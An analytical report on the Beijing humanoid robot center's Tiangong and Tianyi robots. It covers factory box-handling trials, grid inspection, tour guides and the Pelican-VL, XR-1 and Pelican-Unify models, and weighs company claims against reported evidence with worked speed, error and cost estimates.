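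The same reasoning applies in other factories. Beijing News found that robots already working in Chinese factories tend to do tasks that engineers can break down clearly but that still vary a little, for example because parts arrive in different positions or the product changes.

### How fast the robots work

STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that Tianyi put six boxes on shelves in under four minutes and that Tiangong 2.0 moved one box in under a minute and a half.

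| | Tianyi 2.0 | Tiangong 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on | wheels | two legs |
| Time per box | under 40 seconds | under 90 seconds |
| Boxes per hour at that pace | about 90 | about 40 |
| Boxes in eight hours without a pause | about 720 | about 320 |

The calculations in the last two rows assume that the robot keeps up the pace, always has another box waiting and never needs help. Six boxes are too few to confirm these assumptions. Even if Tianyi shelved all six without a mistake, that would show with 95% confidence only that its success rate was above about 61%.

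The two robots may have covered different distances, so the figures also don't show that wheels are more than twice as fast as legs. If Tiangong carried its box 10 metres and then walked back, moving at half a metre per second both ways, walking would take 40 of its 90 seconds. Still, robots in a factory with flat floors have little need for legs.

Changing or charging batteries would reduce Tiangong's output further. If its battery lasted two hours, three five-minute battery changes would reduce output by about ten boxes a shift. If it instead had to plug in for an hour each time, it would need two charges, and output would fall by about 80 boxes.

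A rate of 90 boxes an hour is enough if the assembly line doesn't empty boxes faster than that. Suppose a line makes 40 engines an hour, each engine needs one part of each kind, and each box holds 20 parts of one kind. The line would empty two boxes of each kind an hour, so a robot that shelves 90 boxes an hour could keep up with 45 kinds of part. A robot can be slower than a person and still be fast enough. Its speed would be a problem if a cart had to wait for it or if a late box stopped the line.

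### How heavy are the boxes?

Baptista reports that Tianyi 2.0 lifted boxes of 8 to 12 kg at the factory, while STAR Market Daily gives a current target of 2 to 5 kg. The two figures most likely refer to different things. The heavier loads could be what Tianyi lifted in trials, and the lighter ones what the project aims to handle routinely, perhaps with both robots.

Tiangong's specifications fit the lower range. The center's brochure lists a load of 4 kg for each of Tiangong's arms, so two arms could hold at most 8 kg if they shared the weight equally. The grippers use up some of that capacity, and a box that tilts puts more of its weight on one arm. A limit of 5 kg leaves a sensible margin and matches the weight of the boxes that Fu and colleagues used with Tiangong 2.0 Pro. The brochure gives no load rating for Tianyi's arms.

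At 90 boxes an hour, a robot would lift 1.4 to 3.6 tonnes over an eight-hour shift with the lighter boxes, and 5.8 to 8.6 tonnes with the heavier ones. Lifting the heavier boxes would be much harder on a person's back, so a factory would have more reason to give that job to a robot. But the speeds STAR Market Daily reported may not apply to 12 kg boxes, which a robot would probably have to move more slowly.

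### What went wrong on site

At the factory, the engineers found several problems that they could easily have missed in a clean test hall. Some racks had bent, so their shelves were not where a drawing would show them. The robots also stopped for obstacles that were not there. The gaps around the boxes were only 2 to 3 centimetres, and the boxes needed special grippers.

Bent racks and small gaps make each other worse. A robot can deal with a bent rack by measuring the shelf with its cameras each time, but every measurement has an error, and so do the position of its base and the movement of its arms. If these errors are independent, they combine as

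σ = √(σ_camera² + σ_base² + σ_arm²).

If the typical errors are 5, 5 and 2 millimetres, the combined error is about 7.3 millimetres. A box with 2 centimetres of spare width in total fits only when it is within 1 centimetre of the middle, which would happen about 83% of the time. With 3 centimetres to spare, it would fit about 96% of the time. To reach 99.9% with 2 centimetres to spare, the engineers would have to cut the combined error to about 3 millimetres.

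The angle matters too. A box 40 centimetres wide and 60 deep, with 2 centimetres to spare, jams if it is turned by about two degrees, even if its centre is in the right place. According to the brochure, Tiangong's hands can return to the same position to within 0.2 millimetres, so they are unlikely to be the main source of error. Better cameras would help, and so would letting the robot feel contact with the shelf and correct its aim before it pushes.

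False obstacle alarms involve a harder compromise. A robot carrying a box to a rack has to come very close to solid objects, and its sensors may detect the rack, or even the box, as an obstacle. Engineers can make the sensors less sensitive, but the robot might then fail to stop for a person. It is safer to teach the robot where the rack and the box should be, so that it ignores only those. If one box in a hundred still set off a false alarm and each alarm took two minutes to clear, a robot moving 90 boxes an hour would lose about 3% of its time, and somebody would have to clear an alarm about seven times a shift.

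The need for special grippers says something about how general these robots are. Each finger of Tiangong's standard hand has a rated grip of just over 1 kg, which is fine for small parts but poor for a loaded box. Pressing on the sides of a box isn't much better. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, two flat grippers would each have to push on a 5 kg box with a force of

(5 × 9.81) ÷ (2 × 0.5) ≈ 49 newtons,

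and on a 12 kg box with about 118. A gripper that hooks under the rim needs far less force, but it suits only boxes with a rim. The factory would then have a machine that looks general-purpose but needs a change of hands before it can do a different job.

All of these problems have solutions, but engineers may have to redo much of this work if another factory has different racks and boxes. That would make the robots less usable in Guo's sense, even if they became very reliable at Foton Cummins.

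### What the factory wants from them

On 13 October 2025, less than two months after the Games, Foton Cummins launched its Future Workstation, a design for automated workplaces. "Humanoid robot sorting" is one of its thirteen modules, which also include robot-dog inspection, laser guidance for picking parts and a camera system for tightening bolts. Zheng Qinke, the factory's director, called the workstation "a platform, and more importantly, a concept".

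Zheng also said that people are central to developing intelligent manufacturing. The factory plans for machines to take over heavy and repetitive work while workers deal with anomalies and improve the process. This division of labor is realistic because the robots still stop for obstacles that aren't there.

Kyson credits the workstation with a 25% rise in efficiency and a 5% fall in energy use. These figures cover the whole design, and most of its modules don't involve humanoids, so the figures are not evidence that the robots saved the factory anything.

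### "Unmanned production line" or "early-stage exploration"?

In a press release on 8 January 2026, X-Humanoid (2026) said that Tiangong 2.0 and Tianyi 2.0 were "now operating on the unmanned production line" at the engine factory. The company said the robots picked up, carried and placed boxes autonomously, adapted to different shelf heights and containers, and had successfully moved from controlled tests to "live industrial production".

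Eight months later, Baptista wrote that X-Humanoid's robots had been trialled moving boxes there, and that the factory called the work an early-stage exploration. Both accounts could be literally true, because a robot can handle boxes on a working production line for an hour as an experiment, and the line could be called "unmanned" if no worker normally stands at that point.

But the January announcement makes the step sound finished, which the factory's description does not support. The factory's description is more reliable because the people who run the factory know whether production depends on the robots. It is also more recent, so the robots had apparently not become a routine part of production by September.

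Beijing News divides factory projects into on-site training, trial use on a production line and regular production. Laboratory work comes before these stages and profitable use comes after them, making five steps in all.

| Step | What happens | Evidence that a robot has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | the robot does the task in a test hall or mock-up | repeated successful runs |
| 2. Training on site | engineers adapt it to the factory's own racks, boxes and floors | a list of faults found and fixed |
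| 3. Line trial | it handles parts for real production, with people ready to take over | success rate and interventions per shift |
| 4. Regular production | the factory relies on it shift after shift | months of records on output and stoppages |
| 5. Profitable use | it saves more than it costs | purchase, repair and staff costs set against savings |

The Foton Cummins work has clearly reached the second step, since the engineers found and dealt with faults at the factory. It has probably reached the third, although the reported speeds don't show how many of the boxes supplied real production. There is no good evidence that it has reached the fourth, which would require the factory to depend on the robots.

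The fifth step could be far beyond the fourth. Suppose a robot costs 300,000 yuan, close to the starting price of the research version of Tiangong, and lasts three years. That is 100,000 yuan a year before repairs, electricity and staff time. If a worker costs the factory 120,000 yuan a year and the robot does half as much work in a shift, it saves only 60,000 yuan a year. Working two shifts a day, it would save 20,000 yuan more than it costs, which a few visits from an engineer could use up. MERICS's *UBTech* reports that UBTech put its own Walker S2 humanoid at no more than half the efficiency of a human worker in January 2026, so half is not a pessimistic assumption.

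### Work in power-distribution rooms

Tiangong robots worked in electrical rooms before they worked in the engine factory. In March 2025, Xinmin Weekly (2025) described one in a distribution room belonging to a subsidiary of State Grid, China's largest power company. The robot held a detector against several switchgear cabinets to look for partial discharges, which are small sparks inside damaged insulation. These sparks give off ultrasound and brief electrical pulses that a detector can pick up before the insulation fails completely.

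The robot also opened and closed a bus-tie switch, which connects two sections of the power supply. This task requires much greater reliability than inspection. The robot can retake a reading if it holds the detector badly, but operating the wrong switch could cut off customers' power or cause an electric arc, and a second attempt would not undo the damage. A robot that gets 99% of its movements right might therefore be good enough to inspect cabinets but not to operate them.

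The magazine describes Tiangong as having started work, but gives no figures for robots, working hours or errors. In its January 2026 release, X-Humanoid said it had "implemented" humanoids for high-risk grid inspections with the China Electric Power Research Institute. The involvement of a research institute suggests a trial, and neither account shows that a power company relied on the robots. The main attraction is safety, so a robot could be worth using even if it took much longer than a technician to do an inspection.

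### Guides and trade-show workers

The tour-guide system is the center's closest thing to a regular service. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Releases China's First Fully Autonomous and Unmanned Humanoid Robot Tour Guide* (2025) describes the system's release on 11 December 2025. A Tiangong 2.0 or Tianyi 2.0 leads visitors around an exhibition and explains it. When the group reaches a new area, the software turns on the lights and starts a video. It can also call another robot to give a demonstration.

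The system's response time of under 50 milliseconds applies to coordinating lights, screens and robots. Conversation is slower. According to the brochure, Tianyi will answer within 1.5 seconds. The brochure also describes Tianyi pressing lift buttons and swiping access cards, so a building would not need alterations, and suggests the same robot could receive visitors by day and patrol at night.

Less than a month after the release, X-Humanoid said it was deploying the system "at scale" in unmanned exhibition halls. It did not name the halls or say how many robots or visitors there were. The city government had described use in shopping malls and tourist attractions as something for the future. The evidence for regular service is the center's own statement, though some halls may well use the guides every day.

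A clearer public test came at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, where a robot toured the center's stand, greeted visitors and answered questions without remote control or a prepared script, according to Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026). However, the center had set up the demonstration space itself. Mistakes also matter less in guiding, because a visitor who gets a poor answer can ask again, and the robot rarely has to lift anything.

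The center has also shown industrial work at trade fairs. At the CES technology fair in Las Vegas in January 2026, Tiangong 2.0 sorted parts from a conveyor. If its right arm missed a part, the left arm picked it up. X-Humanoid did not report how often either arm missed.

By November, the center was showing a larger system with Knewbots, a subsidiary of the software company ThunderSoft. Gasgoo's *Knewbots and Beijing Humanoid Unveil Industrial Embodied AI Platform for Logistics* (2026) describes Tianyi robots loading and unloading boxes, picking out screws and assembling valve cores at the CeMAT Asia logistics fair. One scheduling program directs the robots, a driverless forklift that moves heavy pallets, and low carts that carry racks and boxes between storage and the workstations.

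This is a sensible way to use humanoids because forklifts and carts are better at moving heavy loads over a distance. The robots with arms do only the handling at either end, much as at Foton Cummins. The two companies have repeatedly demonstrated such teams of machines since becoming partners in January 2026. They still describe delivering the teams to factories as a plan, so this too counts as demonstration.

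### A satellite link and a pair of running shoes

In January 2026, a Tiangong robot took a document from a driverless vehicle and delivered it to a new aerospace industrial park on the edge of Beijing. It sent live video to a command center through a low-orbit satellite throughout the delivery. Xinhua's *Beijing's 'Embodied Tien Kung' Humanoid Robot Connects to Satellite in Pioneering Trial* (2026) calls this a trial demonstration, which is fair because the robot made a single delivery at a promotional event.

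X-Humanoid reported no lag in the video. A signal takes only about 3 milliseconds to reach a satellite 500 kilometres overhead and come back down, so most of any delay would come from processing the video and passing it through the network. The satellite link could be valuable for inspection or rescue in places without mobile coverage, where a person might need to see what the robot sees or take over. It does not make the robot itself more capable, and a fully autonomous robot would need it less.

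X-Humanoid says it has worked with the sports science laboratory of Li-Ning, a Chinese sportswear company, on long, intensive tests in which humanoid robots run in athletic shoes. A robot can repeat nearly the same stride for hours, which makes it easier to compare two shoes. But it may put different forces on a shoe than a person does, so the laboratory would have to check the results against human runners.

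The center could learn a good deal about its own machines from such tests. At 10 km/h, a robot would need 50 hours to put 500 kilometres on a pair of shoes. Running that far without a breakdown would support a mean time between failures of at least 17 hours, while completing the pilot plant's two-hour test without one would support at least 40 minutes. X-Humanoid has not said how far the robots ran or how often they needed repairs.

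## How far along is the AI for more complex tasks?

Guo told Baptista that the AI for complex autonomous tasks would take longer to develop than a stable body. Ultra's running policies do nothing to speed up that work. A running policy cannot follow an order such as "put these boxes on that shelf", because it has no input for words and no way to represent a box. It also keeps no record of which steps of a task are done, so it could not count the boxes it had moved.

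X-Humanoid is developing other models for such orders. These models can already do many short tasks on real robots, but in the center's most detailed test on a Tiangong, the model tested succeeded in only 72% of attempts.

### From an order to a movement

The center launched its software platform, Huisi Kaiwu, on 12 March 2025. The Beijing News' *First in World! A 'Robot Brain' Capable of Autonomous Decision-Making* (2025) describes robots using it to sort industrial parts, stack blocks, pack goods and clear a desk. According to China Electronics News, the platform's slogans are "one brain, many skills" and "one brain, many machines".

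*Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025), the center's technical report on its model for seeing and planning, explains how an order becomes a movement. In one test, the model controlled a robot arm at a table. The order about the boxes would go through similar stages:

1. Perception: cameras photograph the scene from at least three angles. The model lists the objects and marks points in each picture, such as where to grip a box and where the shelf is free. Each point defines a line from the camera into the room, and the lines from the different cameras cross at the point's position in space.
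2. Planning: the model takes its own list as input and breaks the order into steps. Each step has a point to grip, a direction to move, a target and objects to avoid.
3. Movement: the model turns each step into a function call, a short command such as "grip box 2 at this point". Conventional software then calculates the joint movements. A walking robot would also need a policy like Fu and colleagues' to keep its balance under the load.
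4. Checking: new pictures show whether the box is on the shelf, and the model chooses the next step or tries again.

Checking matters because errors compound. If each box takes four steps and each step succeeds 90% of the time, the robot shelves 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the boxes without a retry. Small errors in the first stage also carry through to the last. If a camera one metre away has a focal length of 600 pixels, marking a point 5 pixels off shifts its estimated position by about 8 millimetres, which is most of the margin on either side of a box at the engine factory.

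The center also used Pelican-VL to direct three robots on a light-bulb inspection line. A wheeled humanoid checked the control cabinet and switched on the power, another robot carried boxes of bulbs, and a two-armed station tested the bulbs and sorted out the defective ones. This is much closer to factory work than a single grasp, but *Pelican-VL 1.0* doesn't report how many bulbs the robots handled or how often a person stepped in.

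### What "no teaching required" leaves people to do

An engineer "teaches" an ordinary industrial robot by moving its arm through a task and recording the positions, which the robot then repeats. If a box is 3 centimetres out of place, the robot may miss it. "No teaching required" means that the robot works out the positions from its cameras, so nobody has to re-record them when a box moves.

People still have a lot to set up. For the method in *Pelican-VL 1.0*, they have to install the cameras and measure each one's position and angle precisely. They have to describe what each robot can do and write the functions that the model can call, adding a new function when a job needs a new kind of movement. The factory also has to choose grippers, mark out safe areas and decide what counts as a finished job.

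Models that learn movements directly usually need demonstrations too. An operator steers the robot through the task many times while software records the camera images and joint positions. If each recording takes two minutes, including putting the objects back, 20 recordings take 40 minutes and 300 take ten hours. The center employs people to produce this kind of data, and Xinhua's *CHINA-BEIJING-EMBODIED INTELLIGENCE-DATA AND TRAINING CENTER (CN)* (2026) shows a staff member recording movements with motion-capture equipment at the center's training base in June.

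### Pelican-VL: seeing and planning

Pelican-VL is a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and produces text. It comes in sizes from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable values), and the center has released the smallest and largest for anyone to use. The center's researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 231 million images and 29,000 hours of video, from which they selected 1.8 million training examples. Each finished version took more than 50,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about two days on a cluster of 1,000 processors.

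The training alternated between two methods. In the reinforcement-learning phase, the model tried each question several times and earned rewards for good answers. The researchers scored a question's difficulty as

difficulty = 1 − success rate,

and put the hardest ones into a second phase, in which the model learned from correct answers. They repeated this cycle three times.

The largest version averaged 63.8 across twelve tests of visual and physical reasoning, up from 53.0 for the model it started from. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, averaged 61.2, so the largest version led it by about 4%. According to TMTPost's *Beijing Robotics Center Releases Pelican-VL*, the center announced a much larger lead of 15.79% over "comparable GPT-5 models". The lead over the smaller GPT-5-Mini, about 12.5% based on the averages, is also below the announced figure.

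Pelican-VL's lead over GPT-5 comes entirely from two tests of locating places or objects from a description. It scored 64.0 and 49.5 on them, against 38.6 and 21.6 for GPT-5. On the other ten tests, GPT-5 led 67.5 to 65.2. Pelican-VL's ability to locate things is useful for finding a free spot on a shelf. But some of the gain may come from practice on similar questions, because *Pelican-VL 1.0* lists several of the test collections, including these two, in its description of the training data.

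The tests also cover little of what a working robot needs. The researchers sorted 27,667 questions from ten public test sets by the ability each required. Only 3.3% were about decisions and planning, while 30.6% were about space and geometry.

A more worrying result for multi-step work comes from a test in ordinary software. A version of the model trained to make function calls scored 90.2% in one category but only 29.8% when it had to make calls over several turns of a conversation. The test did not involve a robot, but a robot told to fill a shelf would also have to make a series of correct calls.

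In the report's most ambitious demonstration, a robot in a living room responded to a single spoken-style instruction by putting shoes on a rack, throwing away rubbish and loading dirty clothes into a washing machine. The researchers describe a success but don't give the number of attempts. In June 2026, Beijing's internet regulator approved Pelican-VL and WoW, the center's model for predicting physical events, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Humanoid Robot Center Secures Regulatory First with Dual Foundational AI Approvals* (2026). The approval is not evidence of how reliably a robot would work with either model.

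### XR-1: from pictures and words to movement

The best evidence from real robots comes from *XR-1* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). XR-1 is a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs arm and gripper movements. X-Humanoid used it to sort parts at CES in January 2026 and says the model can control the robot more than 60 times a second.

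Robot recordings are scarce, so Fan and colleagues wanted XR-1 to learn from videos of people as well. These videos show what happens but contain no joint positions. The researchers trained one network to compress the change between two video frames into a code, and another to compress a robot's movement over the same period into a code of the same kind. For robot recordings, training reduces

L = L_vision + L_motion + L_align,

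where the first two terms measure how well the codes reproduce the picture and the movement, and the third penalises differences between the two codes. For videos of people, only the first term applies. A video of someone lifting a cup can then help, because its code should resemble the code for a robot lifting one.

The training data consisted of about 1.26 million recordings. Most were from Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled from many laboratories, and 59,000 were videos people filmed from their own point of view. The researchers then trained the model further on each robot's tasks and tested it in more than 14,000 attempts on six robots.

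Tiangong 2.0 was a hard test for XR-1 because the model's earlier training had included no data from that robot. XR-1 tried 20 tasks, 20 times each. Its closest rival was π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence.

| Task on Tiangong 2.0 | XR-1 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 90% | 80% |
| Place a circuit | 90% | 60% |
| Pour gear oil | 85% | 75% |
| Insert a toy block | 55% | 20% |
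| Gather tools | 25% | 20% |
| Assemble a valve | 15% | 0% |
| Collect screws | 15% | 0% |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 72.0% | 41.0% |

XR-1 beat π0.5 by a wide margin but did not score above 90% on any task. A score of 90% over 20 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 68% to 99%. At the factory's reported pace of 90 boxes an hour, a robot that failed a tenth of the time would need help nine times an hour.

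XR-1 was weakest at precise work. A year later, the center's Tianyi robots assembled valve cores and picked out screws at the CeMAT Asia fair. This could mean the AI has improved a lot, or the center arranged the parts to make the job easier. Gasgoo gives no success rates for the demonstration.

XR-1 also had trouble when its surroundings changed. On a pair of Franka arms, it succeeded 65% of the time at sweeping up unfamiliar rubbish, but only 30% of the time at hanging a cup under different lighting. Lighting is easier to control in factories than in homes, which is one reason to start with factories.

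These attempts were separate trials judged by people. A robot could score well in them and still overheat, lose its camera calibration or run out of battery during a shift.

### Pelican-Unify: predicting before acting

*Pelican-Unify 1.0* (May 2026) presents the center's newer model, which combines the work of the other two and adds prediction. The model first writes a short explanation of what should happen and what the robot should do, then compresses this into a set of numbers, z. A second network uses z to generate a video of the expected future and the movements that should bring it about.

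This network learns by removing noise. During training, the researchers mix a correct movement x with random noise ε,

x_s = (1 − s)x + sε,

where s is between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict ε − x, the direction from the movement to the noise. To act, it starts from pure noise and works backwards to a movement. The video goes through the same process, and the total training error is a weighted sum of the errors in text, video and movement. The hope is that a model that has to predict a falling box will also learn to avoid movements that make it fall.

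Pelican-Unify succeeded in 93.5% of attempts at 50 simulated two-armed tasks, second to another model's 95.9%. It came first on WorldArena, a test of predicted robot videos, with 66.03 points out of 100. But people in a separate test rated the physical plausibility of its videos at an average of 1.23 out of 2, so some of what it predicts is probably physically impossible.

The researchers also tried the model on a Tiangong and on a single robot arm. The arm learned to plug in a network cable and to apply waterproofing as separate tasks, then did both in sequence on one instruction. This is promising because nobody had shown it the full sequence. It failed mostly when switching from one task to the next. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* gives no success rates for either robot, and partly supports its claim of generalisation with people's ratings of the predicted videos, which don't measure how well the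 robots perform tasks. Its conclusion is more careful: "We do not claim general embodied intelligence."

Alibaba published real-robot results for a similar model in October. *RynnUnify* (2026) reports an average success rate of 46.7% on three tasks. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show which model is better, but it does show that a high score in simulation may be a poor predictor of how a physical robot performs.

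### One general model, or one workstation at a time?

Supporters of a general model argue that real workplaces vary too much for anyone to prepare a robot for every case. China Electronics News makes this argument, noting that objects move, lighting changes and obstacles appear. It quotes Gao Jiyang, chief executive of the robot company Galaxea, as saying that hardware can deliver its full value only if the "brain" keeps improving. The chief executive of X Square Robot told KrASIA that humanoids don't belong in factories and that developers should focus on generalisation. X-Humanoid takes a similar view of AI in its slogans for Huisi Kaiwu, but it does put humanoids in factories.

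The case for training at one workstation is that it works sooner. In August 2026, Unitree's chairman, Wang Xingxing, said that models can succeed nearly 100% of the time in a fixed setting after enough training there, but the rate drops sharply if the objects or surroundings change. China Securities Journal's *宇树科技王兴兴：探索物理AI机器人自进化* ("Unitree's Wang Xingxing explores self-evolving physical AI robots", 2026) reports that he blames errors of centimetres or even millimetres, which robots cannot correct by touch at the last moment. The bent racks and narrow gaps at Foton Cummins would cause this problem.

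Wang himself wants more general models, and Unitree is holding back wider use of its applications until they generalise better. The industry ministry's programme is closer to the workstation approach, since it trains robots at particular workplaces. Li Zhiying, an investment strategist at UBS, also expects factories to come first because their tasks are repetitive and their labour costs are clear.

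Fan and colleagues provide some direct evidence on the dispute. On six tasks with a pair of robot arms, XR-1 averaged 66.7% when it learned only from recordings of those tasks. Broad training in the first stage alone did not improve the average, which was 65.0%. When the second stage also used the center's recordings from many tasks and robots, the average rose to 81.6%. But those recordings included the same type of arm, so the gain does not come purely from general knowledge.

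XR-1 was also given 20 demonstrations of each of 15 new tasks on Tiangong 2.0. The single model did better than rival policies trained separately for each task. This is a good argument for general training when demonstrations are scarce, but a factory with one important job could record hundreds. The most practical approach is probably broad training followed by practice on the particular job, as XR-1 already does.

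The center has also argued for two competing designs for a general model. In one, a planner passes commands to separate movement programs, while in the other, all the parts are trained together. *Pelican-VL 1.0* preferred the first design, using function calls, because engineers can add skills one by one. It also noted that vision-language-action models need more data and struggle with precise work. Six months later, *Pelican-Unify 1.0* argued that separately trained parts limit one another. The first design has an advantage for factories because an engineer can see which command failed.

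More data would help either design. Li Yao, a vice-president of Noitom Robotics, told China Securities Journal that the industry has only about 1% of the data it needs, though his company has an interest in saying so.

Wang would consider it a breakthrough if a robot could complete 80% of tasks on spoken instructions in unfamiliar places such as homes. He expects this in two to three years at the earliest and five to ten at the latest. Even then, a robot that failed at one task in five would be of little use on a production line, so factories would still have to train it on their own racks and boxes.

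## Which jobs does the center plan for, and how do other makers compare?

Jack Guo expects smaller humanoids to find early work in commercial services and light industry, and sees outdoor inspection and emergency rescue as later possibilities for Ultra. Baptista gives no customer, date or number of robots for any of these jobs.

The center's chief executive, Xiong Youjun, has different priorities. In Ningbo Daily's *熊友军：人形机器人的终点 不是跑赢“博尔特”* ("Xiong Youjun: the finish line for humanoids is not outrunning Bolt", 2026), he said that robots should first do work that is dangerous, toxic or unwanted by people. Xinhua reported on 3 December that the center plans to start with industry, then move to commerce and later to homes. Guo was talking specifically about small robots, so he and Xiong may not disagree. But greeting customers in a shop is neither industrial nor dangerous, and the center's tour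 guides are the closest thing it has to a regular service, so commerce may well come first despite the official order.

| Robot | Jobs named so far | Date, customer or quantity announced |
|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Omni | software development, data collection, teaching, guiding, performing; also tight spaces, rescue and home service | launched in August 2026; no customer or quantity |
| Tiangong 3.0 | production lines, warehouses, customer service, car showrooms, maintenance in difficult environments | mass production and delivery planned for the second half of 2026; no customer or quantity |
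| Tiangong Ultra | outdoor inspection, emergency rescue | none |

### Omni: a small robot for developers

Omni comes in flagship, standard and basic versions. According to Beijing Daily, they are for developing algorithms, collecting data, teaching, guiding visitors and performing. The center gives buyers access to the low-level interfaces and the motion-control framework, so a university could replace the center's walking policy with its own.

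Beijing News adds work in tight spaces, emergency rescue and home service to the list. Home service looks premature, since Xiong told Ningbo Daily that homes raise too many safety and legal problems for today's robots. None of the uses listed for the three versions is factory work, so Omni will probably reach laboratories, classrooms and stages before light industry.

A factory job would require more strength and tougher hands. Tiangong 2.0 can hold about 11% of its weight, and at the same ratio Omni could hold about 4 kg. Caijing's *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米* ("Robots have started work, but are still a few millimetres short of covering a shift", 2026) quotes a manager at a robot company where inexpensive hands broke after gripping a 5 kg object about 50 times. At 90 objects an hour, they would last about 33 minutes. More capable hands with touch sensors cost from over 100,000 to several hundred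 thousand yuan, and last only weeks or a few months in continuous industrial use. These figures are for other companies' hands, and Omni's could be better.

Price is another difficulty. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports that Unitree cut the starting price of its R1, which buyers can also program and customise, from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan. The research version of Tiangong started at 299,000 yuan in 2025, ten times as much. Omni therefore has to offer something a cheaper robot doesn't, such as better software, more data or deeper access to the controls. Xiong wants 100,000 developers on the center's hardware and software platforms by the end of 2026, but Ningbo Daily doesn't report how many had joined by November.

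In shops, Omni would need to move safely through crowds and understand speech, but it would rarely have to lift anything. Since the draft ISO standard doesn't cover public places, a shop would need another way to judge whether the robot is safe.

### Tiangong 3.0: the robot meant for work

The most definite plan is for Tiangong 3.0. Gasgoo's *Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics* (2026) reported in June that mass production and delivery would begin in the second half of the year. D-Robotics, a Chinese chip company, supplies the robot's main processor. D-Robotics and the center compressed the center's AI model to less than a fifth of its original size so that it could run on that chip. A robot that runs its model on board can keep working when a factory's wireless network fails, but a smaller model may make more mistakes. Gasgoo gives no success rates from before and after the compression.

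Beijing Daily's *“天工3.0”下半年开启规模化量产* ("Tiangong 3.0 to begin volume production in the second half of the year", 2026) describes Tiangong 3.0 as better at work than the running Ultra, and says its high-torque joints make it strong enough for heavy loads. When the robot launched in February, Beijing Daily reported that it could kneel, bend and turn around while working in confined spaces. This would help with maintenance, where a valve or cable may be close to the floor.

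The two June accounts of its cost differ. Beijing Daily says the combined cost of key parts should fall "significantly", while TMTPost's *北京人形全尺寸通用人形机器人天工3.0将于2026年下半年量产交付* ("X-Humanoid's full-size Tiangong 3.0 to enter mass production and delivery in the second half of 2026") says the whole robot's cost should fall by more than 50%. Neither gives a starting figure.

A fall of that size could decide whether the robot is worth buying. On the same assumptions as for the engine factory (a three-year life and half a worker's output), a 300,000-yuan robot costs 40,000 yuan a year more than it saves. At half the price, it would save 10,000 yuan a year more than it costs, before counting repairs, electricity and staff time. The center would also have to pass the saving on to its customers.

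The August trade fair produced partnerships rather than orders. Beijing Daily lists new partners in smart manufacturing, AI infrastructure, quantum computing, digital twins (virtual copies of real equipment) and big data. Some of these could help develop the robot, but few sound like businesses that need boxes moved. At the same fair, Tiangong 3.0 presented a car to visitors and navigated the crowd without human help. The center wants to put it in car dealerships, although a robot on wheels would do that job equally well.

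Xinhua's December article covers the center's sporting records and the order of its planned uses, but mentions no deliveries of Tiangong 3.0. The center could still start them on time, since the half-year had four weeks left.

### When legs are worth paying for

Legs are worth their extra cost over wheels only if they let the robot do enough work that wheels can't.

Suppose a walking robot costs 40,000 yuan a year more than a wheeled one, and a complete inspection round is worth 200,000 yuan a year. If the wheeled robot can reach 95% of the inspection points, the walking robot adds only 10,000 yuan of work a year, less than its extra cost. If stairs cut the wheeled robot off from 40% of the points, the walking robot adds 80,000 yuan, more than its extra cost. Even then, it may be cheaper to build a ramp or have a person check the upper floor.

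Narrow aisles may be another reason to give robots legs. Science and Technology Daily's *这一川企首批“人形机器人员工”试岗* ("A Sichuan company's first 'humanoid employees' start their trial", 2026) describes two walking humanoids, supplied by another company, at a gas-fired power plant in Neijiang, in south-west China. They are 1.8 metres tall, the same height as Ultra, and their job is to connect and disconnect 6,000-volt equipment. The supplier's project manager said bulkier robots struggle to pass between the cabinets and can knock into them. In August the robots were still training, and the plant expected them to start work in November.

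The mechanics support the manager's argument. A robot on a fixed base starts to tip when it pulls on a handle with a force of about

F = mgb ÷ h,

where m is its mass, b is the distance from its centre of mass to the edge of the base, and h is the height of the handle. For an 80 kg robot, a handle at 1.4 metres and a base that extends 25 centimetres from the centre, this is about 140 newtons. If a narrow aisle limits that distance to 15 centimetres, it drops to 84. A walking robot can fit through the same gap and then put one foot back to brace itself. A wheeled robot could get some of the same benefit from a heavier base or fold-out supports.

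Buyers in the power industry seem to want humanoids for only a small part of the work. Yicai reports that State Grid planned to buy 8,500 robots in 2026 for about 6.8 billion yuan:

- 5,000 four-legged robot dogs
- 3,000 two-armed inspection robots
- 500 humanoids for work on live electrical equipment

Humanoids make up just 6% of the total, and State Grid wants them to handle equipment rather than inspect it. This weakens the case for using Ultra as an inspector. A robot dog can carry a camera over rough ground and is much harder to knock over, while a humanoid becomes useful when the job requires opening a cabinet or using a tool made for people.

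Speed could help on long outdoor routes. At 3 metres per second, Ultra would cover a 3-kilometre pipeline in 17 minutes, instead of 50 at walking pace. It would need about 1.8 metres to stop if it braked gently, which is manageable on an empty path. But if the job only requires pictures, a drone would be even faster.

Li Peigen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Caixin in October that humanoids could be used for industrial work that is dangerous or needs great flexibility, but he questioned whether industry needs them on a large scale. State Grid's planned purchases fit his view well.

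### Why rescue and outdoor inspection are harder than shelving

A robot's mistake is much more disruptive when nobody is nearby. Suppose a robot needs help once every 100 working hours. In a warehouse, a worker might restart it in five minutes. At a remote electrical substation, a technician might need four hours to get there and back, which is 48 times as much staff time, and the site would go uninspected in the meantime.

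Liang Shouyu, an AI specialist at China Southern Power Grid, told Yicai in November that robots at unstaffed substations would have to recharge themselves, avoid obstacles and get up after a fall, all without touching live equipment. He said people could not provide remote backup once thousands of robots were at work. According to Yicai, critical actions need close to 100% reliability. People in the industry expect large-scale use to be several years away.

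Robots also still struggle with basic handling. Many teams in a recent robot contest for the power industry failed to open a cabinet door, which Liang attributed to weak decision-making over a long sequence of steps. Energy and inspection are two of the center's five target fields, so the problem affects its plans for Tiangong 3.0 as much as Guo's plans for Ultra.

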